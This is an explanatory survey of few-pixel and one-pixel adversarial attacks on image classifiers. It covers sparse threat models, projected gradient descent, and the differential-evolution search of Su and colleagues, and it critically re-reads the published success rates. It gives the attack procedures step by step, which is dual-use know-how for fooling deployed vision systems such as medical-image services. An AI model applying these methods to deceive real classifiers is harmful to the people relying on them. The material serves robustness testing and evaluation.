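# Few-pixel attacks on image classifiers and their sparse and ℓ1 threat models

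## Pixel changes, norms and perturbation sets

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A few-pixel attack starts from a correctly labelled picture and searches for a version that the classifier labels wrongly, changing no more than a small number of pixels, or in the extreme case one. The attacker may give those pixels any colour. Most research on deliberately altered images instead studies faint changes spread over the whole picture, and the usual robustness tests were developed around such changes.

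People test the sparse case for practical and theoretical reasons. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, point to broken pixels on LED screens that fool object detectors and stickers on road signs that make a self-driving system fail. Such changes are visible, but a person still reads the sign correctly. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), who ran the original one-pixel experiment in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, also wanted to study the model's geometry. Running one pixel through all its possible values gives a very thin slice of the space of images, which can help locate the borders between classes.

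### From pixel values to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel for brightness, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 × 32, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values.

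The network passes these values through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a fixed non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the softmax function then usually turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the class with the largest number. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

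An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is close to an original that the classifier gets right. The threat model specifies what "close" means and what the attacker has to work with. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes in it the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the classifier, and the set of allowed changes.

### Measuring a change

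Subtract the original image from the altered one, value by value, and call the resulting list of differences δ. Four measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- ℓ1 is the sum of their absolute values.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

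The last three are norms in the mathematical sense. ℓ0 is often called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. For colour images, ℓ0 can count either pixels or single channel values. Here a changed colour pixel counts once, however many of its three channels change, unless a source says otherwise. A limit on any of these measures is called a budget. The altered image must also stay inside the image box, the range of valid values, which here is 0 to 1 for each value. In a few-pixel attack, only the box limits how far a chosen pixel may move.

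Turning one black pixel white in a 32 × 32 colour image raises three values from 0 to 1. The change affects one pixel and has an ℓ1 norm of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, an ℓ2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.73 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The table compares it with a faint change to the whole image and with the budgets that testers usually allow on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 are the settings of a public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The ℓ1 budget of 12 is the one *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses.

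| | Pixels | Values | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Usual budget | none | none | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

Changing one pixel from black to white takes about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget and about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A pixel of any colour can be changed by more than either budget allows, because each channel value between 0 and 1 lies at least 0.5 from one end of the range. Some replacement therefore differs from the original pixel by at least 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 0.87 in ℓ2. An attack that uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one pixel can shift its three channels by only 0.29 each. A classifier may therefore pass the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests without being tested on a full one-pixel change. The ℓ1 budget, by contrast, allows up to four pixels to change from black to white.

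Zhong and Liu measured this gap on four published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Their accuracy was 85% to 92% on unaltered test images, but fell to between 5.3% and 6.7% when an attacker could alter 20 pixels. Four classifiers trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 did little better, at 4.9% to 14.1%. Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, so these figures don't show how often changing a single pixel would be enough to cause an error.

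### The shape of the ℓ0 ball

Su and colleagues illustrate the set of few-pixel changes with an image of three grey pixels. Such an image is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point parallel to that pixel's axis. The pixel budget t is the largest number of pixels that may change. If t is 1, the reachable images lie on three perpendicular lines that cross at the original. If t is 2, they lie on three planes through the original, one for each pair of pixels. The image box limits the lines to segments and the planes to rectangles. The set of all valid images that differ from the original in at most t pixels is called the ℓ0 ball.

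The ℓ0 ball is also not convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the original is all black, (0, 0, 0), and t is 1. The images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (½, ½, 0), is not, because it differs from the original in two pixels. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and the image box are all convex.

The number of pieces grows rapidly with image size. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the ball as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of t pixels. Each piece has t times as many dimensions as there are colour channels. For a CIFAR-10 image, one pixel gives 1,024 three-dimensional cubes that meet at the original image, two pixels give 523,776 six-dimensional pieces, and five pixels give about nine trillion pieces. The paper also works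 out the smallest convex set that contains the ball.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Convexity matters because the standard attack leans on it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the original image or a random point near it and repeats two operations. It computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, with respect to every pixel value, and takes a step in a direction that raises the loss. Then it projects, which means replacing the result by the nearest point of the allowed set S:

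x_new = P_S(x + η · s(∇L(x)))

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, η the step size, s the rule that turns the gradient into a direction, and P_S the projection. Both s and P_S are simple for an ℓ∞ budget. The rule s keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and P_S clips each value to within 8/255 of the original and to the image box.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that PGD is a good test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their finding was for ℓ∞ balls and does not carry over to ℓ0 balls, where the projection has to keep a few pixels and reset the rest. Zhong and Liu report that a PGD attack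 built this way is very likely to get stuck in a local maximum. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) centres its analysis on a second difficulty, which is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a full change to one pixel is not tiny.

Adversarial training uses such an attack to build a sturdier model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

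min over θ of the average, over training images x, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum the trainer's. In practice the trainer attacks each fresh batch of images with the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Such training aims at the set S and promises nothing outside it, which fits the collapse of the ℓ∞-trained classifiers at 20 pixels. It also depends on an attack that comes near the inner maximum, and with a pixel budget that is the hard part.

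### What a tester has to fix beforehand

A limit of 24 changes can refer to pixels or to individual channel values. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel as changed if any of its three channels differs, and so do Zhong and Liu. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead let their attack alter each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image independently and count the changed values. A limit of t pixels allows changes to as many as 3t values, three times as many as a limit of t values. Any change to t values touches at most t pixels, so a classifier that withstands every 24-pixel change also withstands every 24-value change, but the reverse does not follow.

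In their Sparse-RS paper, Croce and colleagues call the two threat models "not directly comparable", and their results can differ widely between the two at the same numerical budget. They ran the same type of attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, once with a budget of 24 pixels and once with a budget of 24 values. The classifier trained against ℓ2 changes gave wrong answers on 85.7% of images with the pixel budget and 63.4% with the value budget. For the classifier trained against ℓ1 changes, the shares were 81.0% and 38.3%.

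Counting changed pixels rather than changed channel values can even reverse a ranking of attacks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) presents one attack that limits the number of changed pixels and another that limits the number of changed values. Against a small CIFAR-10 network, the first needed to change 6 pixels and 18 values, and the second 10 pixels and 14 values. For photographs the pixel is the more natural unit, because a viewer sees a changed dot whether one channel changed or all three.

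The tester must also decide whether to limit the size of each change. A strict few-pixel attack sets no such limit. Adding a limit makes the changes harder to see, but it also makes the attack much harder. When Heshmati and colleagues also restricted the size of the changes, so that the largest change averaged about 0.03, the number of pixels changed on the same network rose from 6 to 48.

The number of pixels an attack needs also depends on its goal, so targeted and untargeted results at the same pixel budget are not directly comparable. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In the hardest targeted case, where the attacker had to reach the class that the network ranked least likely, the unrestricted pixel version needed 16 pixels instead of 6. On ResNet152, a much larger network for the thousand-class ImageNet collection,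 the count rose from 98 to 396.

Finally, a threat model specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be all the scores or just the predicted label. Carlini and Wagner argue that the white-box assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because an outsider who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original.

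### Success rate and robust accuracy

Success rate and robust accuracy are two easily confused measures of an attack's outcome. The success rate is the share of attacked images whose predicted class the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both with and without the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack on those 900 changes the predicted class of 630. The success rate is 70% (630 of 900), and robust accuracy is 27% (270 of 1,000).

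Papers compute success rates over different sets of images, so the denominator needs checking in each one. In its query-efficiency tests, Sparse-RS attacks only images that the classifier initially gets right. Cinà and colleagues run their attack on the whole test set and count an image that the model already misclassifies as a success with zero changes. By that rule, the example above has a success rate of 73%. The difference is larger for a weak classifier. One with 60% accuracy gives the attack a success rate of 40% before any pixel is changed.

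True robust accuracy measures how often a classifier stays correct under every allowed change, but an attack tries only some of those changes. Croce and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy measured for their RobustBench leaderboard as an upper bound, and note that computing the exact value is intractable in general. The bound is looser when the attack is weaker. In Zhong and Liu's comparison, one of the ℓ∞-trained classifiers has a robust accuracy of 49.4% at 20 pixels against an older attack called SparseFool, but only 5.9% against sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two gradient-based searches and one random search. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed change alters the prediction or finds one that does.

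## The one-pixel attack and how to read its success rates

Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph can produce about 17 billion different images, because the pixel can be in any of 1,024 positions and take any of 16.8 million colours. That is too many to run through a classifier for every test photograph, so Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a general search method that keeps a pool of trial solutions and improves it by combining its members. Their attack is black-box and uses only the class probabilities. The paper appeared in 2017, and a journal version followed in 2019.

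### How the search works

A candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B). The first two give the position of the pixel, and the other three give its new red, green and blue values on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A three-pixel attack joins three such lists into one candidate. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Positions come from a uniform distribution over the image, colour values from a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
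2. Apply each candidate to the original image, run the classifier and record the candidate's fitness.
3. Make 400 children, each by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
4. Compare each child with the one candidate that has the same place in the list, and keep the fitter of the two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

A targeted attack uses the probability of the target class as its fitness and tries to raise it, while the untargeted attack on ImageNet uses the probability of the true class and tries to lower it. A targeted run on CIFAR-10 stops early once the target class passes 50%, because no other class can then be more probable. An ImageNet run stops once the true class falls below 5%. This doesn't guarantee an error, because with a thousand classes all the others could be even less probable, so the attacker then checks whether another class has overtaken the true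 one.

Standard differential evolution builds a child from three candidates a, b and c by the rule

child = a + F · (b − c)

where F, the scale, is 0.5 in this attack. Suppose a = (12, 20, 200, 40, 90), b = (16, 10, 250, 30, 60) and c = (10, 14, 150, 90, 20). Then b − c is (6, −4, 100, −60, 40), half of that is (3, −2, 50, −30, 20), and the child is (15, 18, 250, 10, 110). The new pixel lies a few places away from a's pixel and is a stronger red. Early on, the candidates lie far apart and the steps are long. As the pool gathers around a few promising pixels the differences shrink, and the steps shrink with them.

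Su and colleagues print this rule with a plus between b and c, which is almost certainly a misprint. In the example, the plus would give (25, 32, 400, 100, 130), with a red value far above the maximum of 255. Because positions are always positive, every child would also land further right and further down than a, and many would soon fall outside the image. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) repeats the plus but describes the term as the difference between two individuals. Code based on either paper should use the minus.

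Two other details matter when repeating the experiment. The attack omits the crossover step used in many versions of differential evolution, which swaps some of the child's numbers for those of the candidate it will compete with. The bell curve also puts nearly a third of the initial colour values below 0 or above 255, so an implementation has to bring them back into that range. If it clips them, about a sixth of the values start at 0 and another sixth at 255, which tilts the search towards extreme colours.

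### What the attack achieved

Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. The All Convolutional Network (AllConv) omits the usual pooling layers, Network in Network (NiN) puts small networks inside its layers, and VGG16 is deeper, with 16 layers. For each network, they drew 500 images from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They ran nine targeted attacks on every image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one of the nine worked. They later ran untargeted attacks directly on 500 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set.

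| Network | Accuracy before attack | Kaggle set, one-pixel attack | Kaggle set, random search | Original test set, one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 86.94% | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 87.70% | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 85.45% | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The last three columns show untargeted success rates. The accuracies are from the Kaggle experiment. The 68.36% for CIFAR-10 in the paper's abstract is the mean of the three Kaggle results.

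Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. On the Kaggle images, a single targeted run succeeded 19.82% of the time against AllConv, 23.15% against NiN and 17.09% against VGG16, so an average image could reach about two of the nine wrong classes. Some images never changed class, while one dog image could be changed to all nine other classes on AllConv, each with nearly 100% confidence. On the original test set, the targeted rates for the three networks were only 3.56%, 4.93% and 6.00%, respectively.

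Successful attacks took an average of 16,000 classifier evaluations on AllConv, 12,400 on NiN and 20,000 on VGG16. At 400 evaluations per generation, this is 31 to 50 generations. The attacks changed each channel of the chosen pixel by 123 to 145 steps on average, about half the brightness range and fifteen times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps.

Errors clustered in certain pairs of classes. For example, images of cats were easily misclassified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. Most pairs were about equally easy in both directions, but on the original test set ships were often misclassified as airplanes and seldom the reverse. Su and colleagues suggest that such lopsided pairs reflect how close a class's images lie to its border and how wide its region is. These pairs differed between networks, so they are hard for an attacker to exploit in general.

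Allowing three pixels instead of one raised untargeted success on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%, and targeted success from 19.82% to 40.57%. The five-pixel results are 86.34% untargeted and 44.00% targeted, but the text attributes them to AllConv while the caption of the results table attributes them to NiN. If the text is right, allowing two more pixels did not raise untargeted success. That would be a failure of the search, because every three-pixel change is also a permitted five-pixel change. If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, and comparing them reveals little about the effect of adding pixels.

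On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet on 150 images resized to 227 × 227 pixels and succeeded on 16.04% of them. That is about 24 images, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 10% to 22%. The low rate doesn't show that large images are safer, because the search could make at most 40,000 evaluations and so could not have tried all 51,529 pixel positions in an image. On CIFAR-10, the same limit allows about 39 evaluations per position.

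### Why the two CIFAR-10 results differ

The one-pixel attack's success rates near 70% and near 30% on CIFAR-10 come from different test sets. The standard set has 10,000 images, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, whereas the Kaggle set has 300,000. Su and colleagues inspected the Kaggle images and found duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and a few random bad pixels. They chose the set because real images also contain unknown noise. But a network is less confident about a damaged image, so its answer is easier to change, which would help explain the gap in success rates.

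The two experiments also selected images differently. The attack ran only on correctly classified images from the original test set, but on all images from the Kaggle set, where the network's own prediction served as the "true" label. If the network misclassified a cat as a dog and changing one pixel switched its prediction to "cat", that counted as a success even though the attack had corrected the error.

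If AllConv's accuracy on the Kaggle images is about 87%, counting images it already misclassified could inflate its success rate by about five percentage points at most. Out of 100 images, 13 are wrong from the start, and the attack changes the answer on 69. Even if all 13 are among the 69, the attack still changes 56 of the 87 correct ones, or 64%. The same calculation gives at least 69% for NiN and 57% for VGG16. For misclassified images alone to explain the drop in AllConv's success rate to 22.60%, its accuracy on the attacked images would have to be as low as about 40% before the attack. That is possible if the 500 images were badly damaged, but then the damage would explain the drop.

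Using nine targeted runs instead of one untargeted run seems to change the success rate little. Su and colleagues tried both methods on the original test set, using 300 images for the targeted runs. The targeted runs gave success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the untargeted rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. The comparison is not exact because the targeted runs were shorter, with 300 candidates and 50 generations.

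The researchers also changed the networks between the two experiments, removing a pooling layer from NiN and a normalisation step from AllConv. VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images, but AllConv was the hardest on the original set. Because both the images and the networks changed, the experiments cannot separate their effects. Testers usually want to know how often changing one pixel can spoil a correct answer on ordinary test images. The relevant success rates are 22.60% for AllConv, 35.20% for NiN and 31.40% for VGG16. Each is based on 500 images, so the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. AllConv is therefore probably harder to fool than the other two, but the order of NiN and VGG16 could be due to chance.

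### What random guessing adds

The random-search column shows how much of the Kaggle result came from differential evolution. The baseline repeatedly picks a random pixel, gives it a random colour and checks the classifier's answer. It fooled AllConv on almost half of the images but VGG16 on only 15.57%, so differential evolution contributed most of the successes against VGG16.

How remarkable this is depends on the number of guesses, which is unclear. Su and colleagues write that random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. The second number also conflicts with their settings for differential evolution, since 400 candidates over 100 generations make 40,000. If 100 random guesses have an even chance of success on an image, about 1 in 145 single-pixel changes to it works. With 80,000 guesses, 1 in 115,000 is enough. Successful changes would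 therefore be common in many of these images if random search made 100 guesses, but could be very rare if it made 80,000.

A tester should run random guessing with the same number of evaluations as the attack. If both succeed at similar rates, the classifier can be fooled without a clever search. If random guessing fails and the attack succeeds, testing with only a weak attack would have made the classifier look more robust than it is.

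### From success rate to robust accuracy

When the attack runs only on correctly classified images, the conversion is simple:

robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Suppose a network labels 90% of the original test images correctly and the one-pixel attack succeeds on 35.20% of those, the rate for NiN. Robust accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.648, or 58.3%. With AllConv's rate of 22.60%, it would be 69.7%. The 90% is an assumption because the paper gives accuracies only for the Kaggle experiment. Both results are upper bounds, like any robust accuracy measured with an attack.

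The robust accuracy implied by AlexNet's 16.04% attack success rate depends on the denominator, which is unclear. AlexNet's accuracy was 57.26%, so it misclassified about 43% of the images before the attack. Those errors cannot have counted automatically as successes, or the success rate would have been at least 43%. If the 16.04% refers only to correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 48.1%. If it refers to all 150 images, and success means changing the network's prediction, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 41.2% to 57.26%, depending on how many of the changed predictions had been correct.

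The confidence figures also need careful reading. When the attack on AlexNet succeeded, the winning wrong class had an average probability of only 22.91%, because the search had lowered the true class's probability without promoting any particular wrong class. On the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images, where each run promoted one target class, the average was between 65% and 79%. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would have caught many of the AlexNet errors and far fewer of the others.

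### The earlier local search

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already tested single-pixel changes in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016). Their networks took images rescaled to include negative and positive values. They picked pixels at random and replaced each channel value with a fixed number p, keeping the original sign. On each of 1,000 images per dataset, they tried half as many pixels as the image contains, one at a time, and they counted only images the network had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the network's prediction.

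That number is not comparable with any in the table above, because a value of 100 lies far outside the image box. Smaller values sometimes worked too. With p = 1, changing one pixel switched the classifier's label from automobile to truck in one case and from cat to dog in another. Su and colleagues write that this earlier work included no systematic measurements for single pixels. They cite the conference version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017), which leaves out the one-pixel experiment.

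The main method in both versions is a greedy local search that keeps pixel values within the allowed range. It starts with a random tenth of the pixel positions. In each round, it tests the candidate pixels one at a time, giving each a strong trial value and measuring how far the probability of the true class falls. It then permanently changes the five pixels that cause the largest drops, multiplying their values by 1.5 and wrapping any that exceed the range around to its other end. The next round tests the pixels in small squares around those five. The search stops when the classifier first gives a wrong answer, or after 150 rounds.

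On CIFAR-10 this looks far stronger than the one-pixel attack, with 97.89% against NiN and 97.98% against a VGG network. Su and colleagues list these numbers as success rates next to their own. They are in fact error rates over the whole test set, and they include the images that the networks got wrong without any attack. Subtracting those gives the share of correct answers that the search overturned:

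| Data and network | Error before attack | Error after attack | Correct answers overturned | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 16.54% | 97.89% | 97.5% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 19.79% | 97.98% | 97.5% | 31 |
| STL-10, NiN | 35.47% | 52.65% | 26.6% | 108 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 276 |

Excluding images the network already misclassified barely changes the CIFAR-10 figure, because the attack overturned nearly every correct answer. For STL-10, a collection of 96 × 96 photographs, it halves the figure. The error rate under attack was 52.65%, but the attack changed only about a quarter of the correct answers.

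The average of 33 pixels covers only successful attacks, and the search could change up to 750 pixels, nearly three quarters of a CIFAR-10 image. Some images needed fewer than 33 pixels and others more, so the average doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with a strict budget, such as 30 pixels.

The success rates of 35.20% for one pixel and 97.5% for about 33 pixels were measured on separately trained networks, and neither experiment traced how the rate changes between those pixel counts. The caption of the comparison table by Su and colleagues concludes that one pixel is enough for most natural images. Only the Kaggle figures would support "most", since their own entries in the table are 35.20% and 31.40%.

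Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tested an attacker who cannot query the target network. They built altered images against one NiN network and tested them on variants trained with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. The variants also misclassified between 25% and 43% of the images.

### Five pixels with smaller colour changes

A single pixel that carries the whole change is often easy to see. In their 2018 paper Su and colleagues therefore spread the change over five pixels and made the search pay for large colour changes. The new fitness, which the search tries to lower, is

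fitness = 0.25 · P + 0.75 · C

where P is the probability of the true class and C measures the average colour change per altered pixel as a fraction of 256 brightness steps. The colour term has three times the weight because, in their trials, lowering P was much easier than keeping C low. A run stops early only if the fitness falls below 0.007. Even with P at zero, that requires a colour change of little more than two steps, so the runs typically used up all 40,000 evaluations.

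With a scale F of 0.1, the attack changed the network's prediction on 71.86% of images for AllConv, 77.64% for NiN and 56.49% for VGG16. The average colour change was 15 to 23 steps, compared with well over 100 for the one-pixel attack. As in the Kaggle experiment, the reference label was the network's own prediction, so these figures can include images that the network had already misclassified.

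On VGG16 the five-pixel rate is lower than the 63.53% for one pixel on the Kaggle images. Allowing more pixels to change can't make a classifier harder to fool if they can take any colour, so the lower rate is probably due to the penalty on colour changes, perhaps together with a different sample of images. The variant therefore measures how often a search that favours faint changes succeeds, and is weak evidence about robustness to a strict five-pixel limit.

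Su and colleagues also tried several settings of the search on AllConv. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average colour change grew from 20.32 to 25.71 steps. Nine combinations of crossover for positions and colours gave success rates between 70.86% and 72.29%. They infer that a harmful position and its colour belong together, so borrowing one without the other doesn't help. But these differences are smaller than the sampling error for 500 images, about two percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that crossover makes no measurable difference here.

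One result looks doubtful. On 250 ImageNet images, the attack changed AlexNet's answer in 31.87% of cases by altering five of 51,529 pixels, with an average colour change of 2.36 brightness steps. Ordinary JPEG compression disturbs an image far more than this. If the figure is right, nearly a third of those images were almost exactly on a border between classes. The experiment needs to be repeated before other work relies on it.

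### One-pixel studies since then

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, searched three databases for work published between October 2017 and February 2026 and kept 32 studies. Differential evolution remains the most common method in these studies, and CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset. The reviewers rate only four studies as using highly diverse data. They judge 28 to be reproducible in principle, but found only two with full code repositories.

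Success rates in the collection vary enormously:

- On patches from breast-cancer slides, one pixel made a classifier miss dividing cells in 91% of cases, and its average confidence that such cells were present fell from 0.96 to 0.10. The opposite error, seeing dividing cells in normal tissue, was harder to provoke.
- On breast ultrasound images, a one-pixel test lowered a network's accuracy from 88% to 69%. If those are accuracies over the same images, the attack overturned about 22% of the correct answers.
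- For networks that watch for intrusions on a quantum communication link, the rate was 52.8% with one pixel and 97.4% with three. The "images" there are matrices of measurements.
- For facial expressions, rates ran from 26% to 77% depending on the collection.

Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by such figures, because the studies differ in data, networks, goals and scoring. The text of their review quotes an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10 for the CriPI method, but only a later table shows that the attack changed five pixels. The review also credits Su and colleagues with a 58.68% success rate against LeNet, a small early network they never attacked. A tester should check any of these numbers in the original study before citing it.

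Almost all the evidence concerns convolutional networks. None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together, resist one-pixel changes better or worse than convolutional networks do. Morshed and colleagues suggest that mixing a pixel into its patch might reduce the pixel's influence, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

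There is even less evidence about physical attacks. In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker edits the stored image and feeds it directly to the network, with no camera in between. The review reports one physical test, on traffic signs, in which the attack succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. Blur, sensor noise, resizing and compression can erase a single altered pixel, so Morshed and colleagues regard the one-pixel attack mainly as a way to probe a model and only to a limited extent as a practical threat. Systems that accept digital files directly, such as cloud services for medical images, have no camera to blur the pixel away, and Morshed and colleagues recommend testing these systems against digital changes.

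## Why one pixel can change a classifier's answer

One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet changing it made between 23% and 35% of correct answers on the original test set wrong. Some researchers have looked for the cause by tracing the change through the network's layers. Others have used geometry to estimate how many values an attacker must change to move an image from one class to another. Their estimates range from about the number of classes to dozens or even thousands.

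### How the change spreads

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values in a small window by learned weights and adds up the results. The filter's outputs form a grid called a feature map. The part of the image that can affect one output is that output's receptive field. With 3 × 3 windows, a pixel affects 3 × 3 positions after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. The network's design therefore makes a pixel's reach grow with depth, but it doesn't determine how strong the effect is.

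Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured its strength in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. They ran the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 images and compared the feature maps of the original and altered versions. Their propagation map for layer i is

PM_i = max over k of |F_i,k(x) − F_i,k(x′)|

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and F_i,k the feature map of filter k. At each position, the map keeps the largest difference found in any filter. A variant takes the average over the filters instead. The 2019 formulas omit the absolute-value signs, which appear in the workshop version, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2020). They matter, because without them the maximum ignores features that the new pixel strengthened, and rises and falls cancel in the average.

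In a successful attack, the disturbance began as a small spot and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map, where some values changed by nearly as much as the largest value in the original map. Failed attacks varied. On a cat image, the disturbance had almost vanished by the last layer. On a horse image, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. On an airplane image, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

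Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded. The pixels changed in successful attacks tended to be nearer the centre of the image, where the object usually is. But the average disturbance in each layer was very similar for successes and failures. Spreading explains how one pixel can reach the output, but the label changes only if the disturbance moves the class scores far enough in the right direction. A propagation map measures only the size of the disturbance, so it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

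### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on the much smaller LeNet. After each success, they applied the same change to the original image at a randomly chosen adjacent pixel and, separately, at a random pixel from anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
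| Still successful on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Still successful on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks. An adjacent pixel worked about seven times as often as a random one on LeNet and ten times as often on the ResNet. The random-pixel rates imply that the same change would work at an average of about 50 positions per successfully attacked image on LeNet and 32 on the ResNet. A few very fragile images could account for much of these averages.

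Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, not single pixels or neurons. Adjacent pixels fall in mostly the same receptive fields, so changing either one disturbs mostly the same outputs. They see further support in the adjacent-pixel rates of two very different networks, because the difference between the rates is within sampling error.

The results show that vulnerable pixels cluster in small regions, but they are weaker evidence that receptive fields are the cause. Moving a pixel by one position changes which filter weight multiplies it, and therefore the filter's output, and about two thirds of the attacks failed after the move. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to have similar colours and belong to the same object, which could make them similarly sensitive in any network. Both tested networks were convolutional, so the experiment cannot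 separate the two possible causes.

Vargas and Su add the hypothesis that a successful pixel draws the network's "attention" away from the object. If so, the attack should change the saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They do not test this.

### Nearness to the boundary

A simpler explanation, suggested by the horse and airplane images, is that some images lie near a decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. Changing one pixel disturbed both images strongly, but the horse ended up close to the boundary of its class while the airplane stayed far inside. Su and colleagues cite earlier evidence that many images lie near a boundary. A one-pixel attack searches for that boundary by changing the color values of a single pixel.

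The margin, the true class's lead over its closest rival, makes this more precise. If the network is roughly linear over the range of the change, then

new margin ≈ old margin + g_R·δ_R + g_G·δ_G + g_B·δ_B

where the δ terms are the changes to the pixel's red, green and blue values, and each g is the rate at which the margin responds. Suppose a dark pixel has the value 0.2 in all three channels, and the margin falls by 1 for every unit of increase in any of them. Turning the pixel white adds 0.8 to each channel and lowers the margin by 2.4. An image with a margin of 2 changes class, while an image with a margin of 5 does not. Success therefore requires a small enough margin and a sensitive enough pixel, with room left in the image box to move it.

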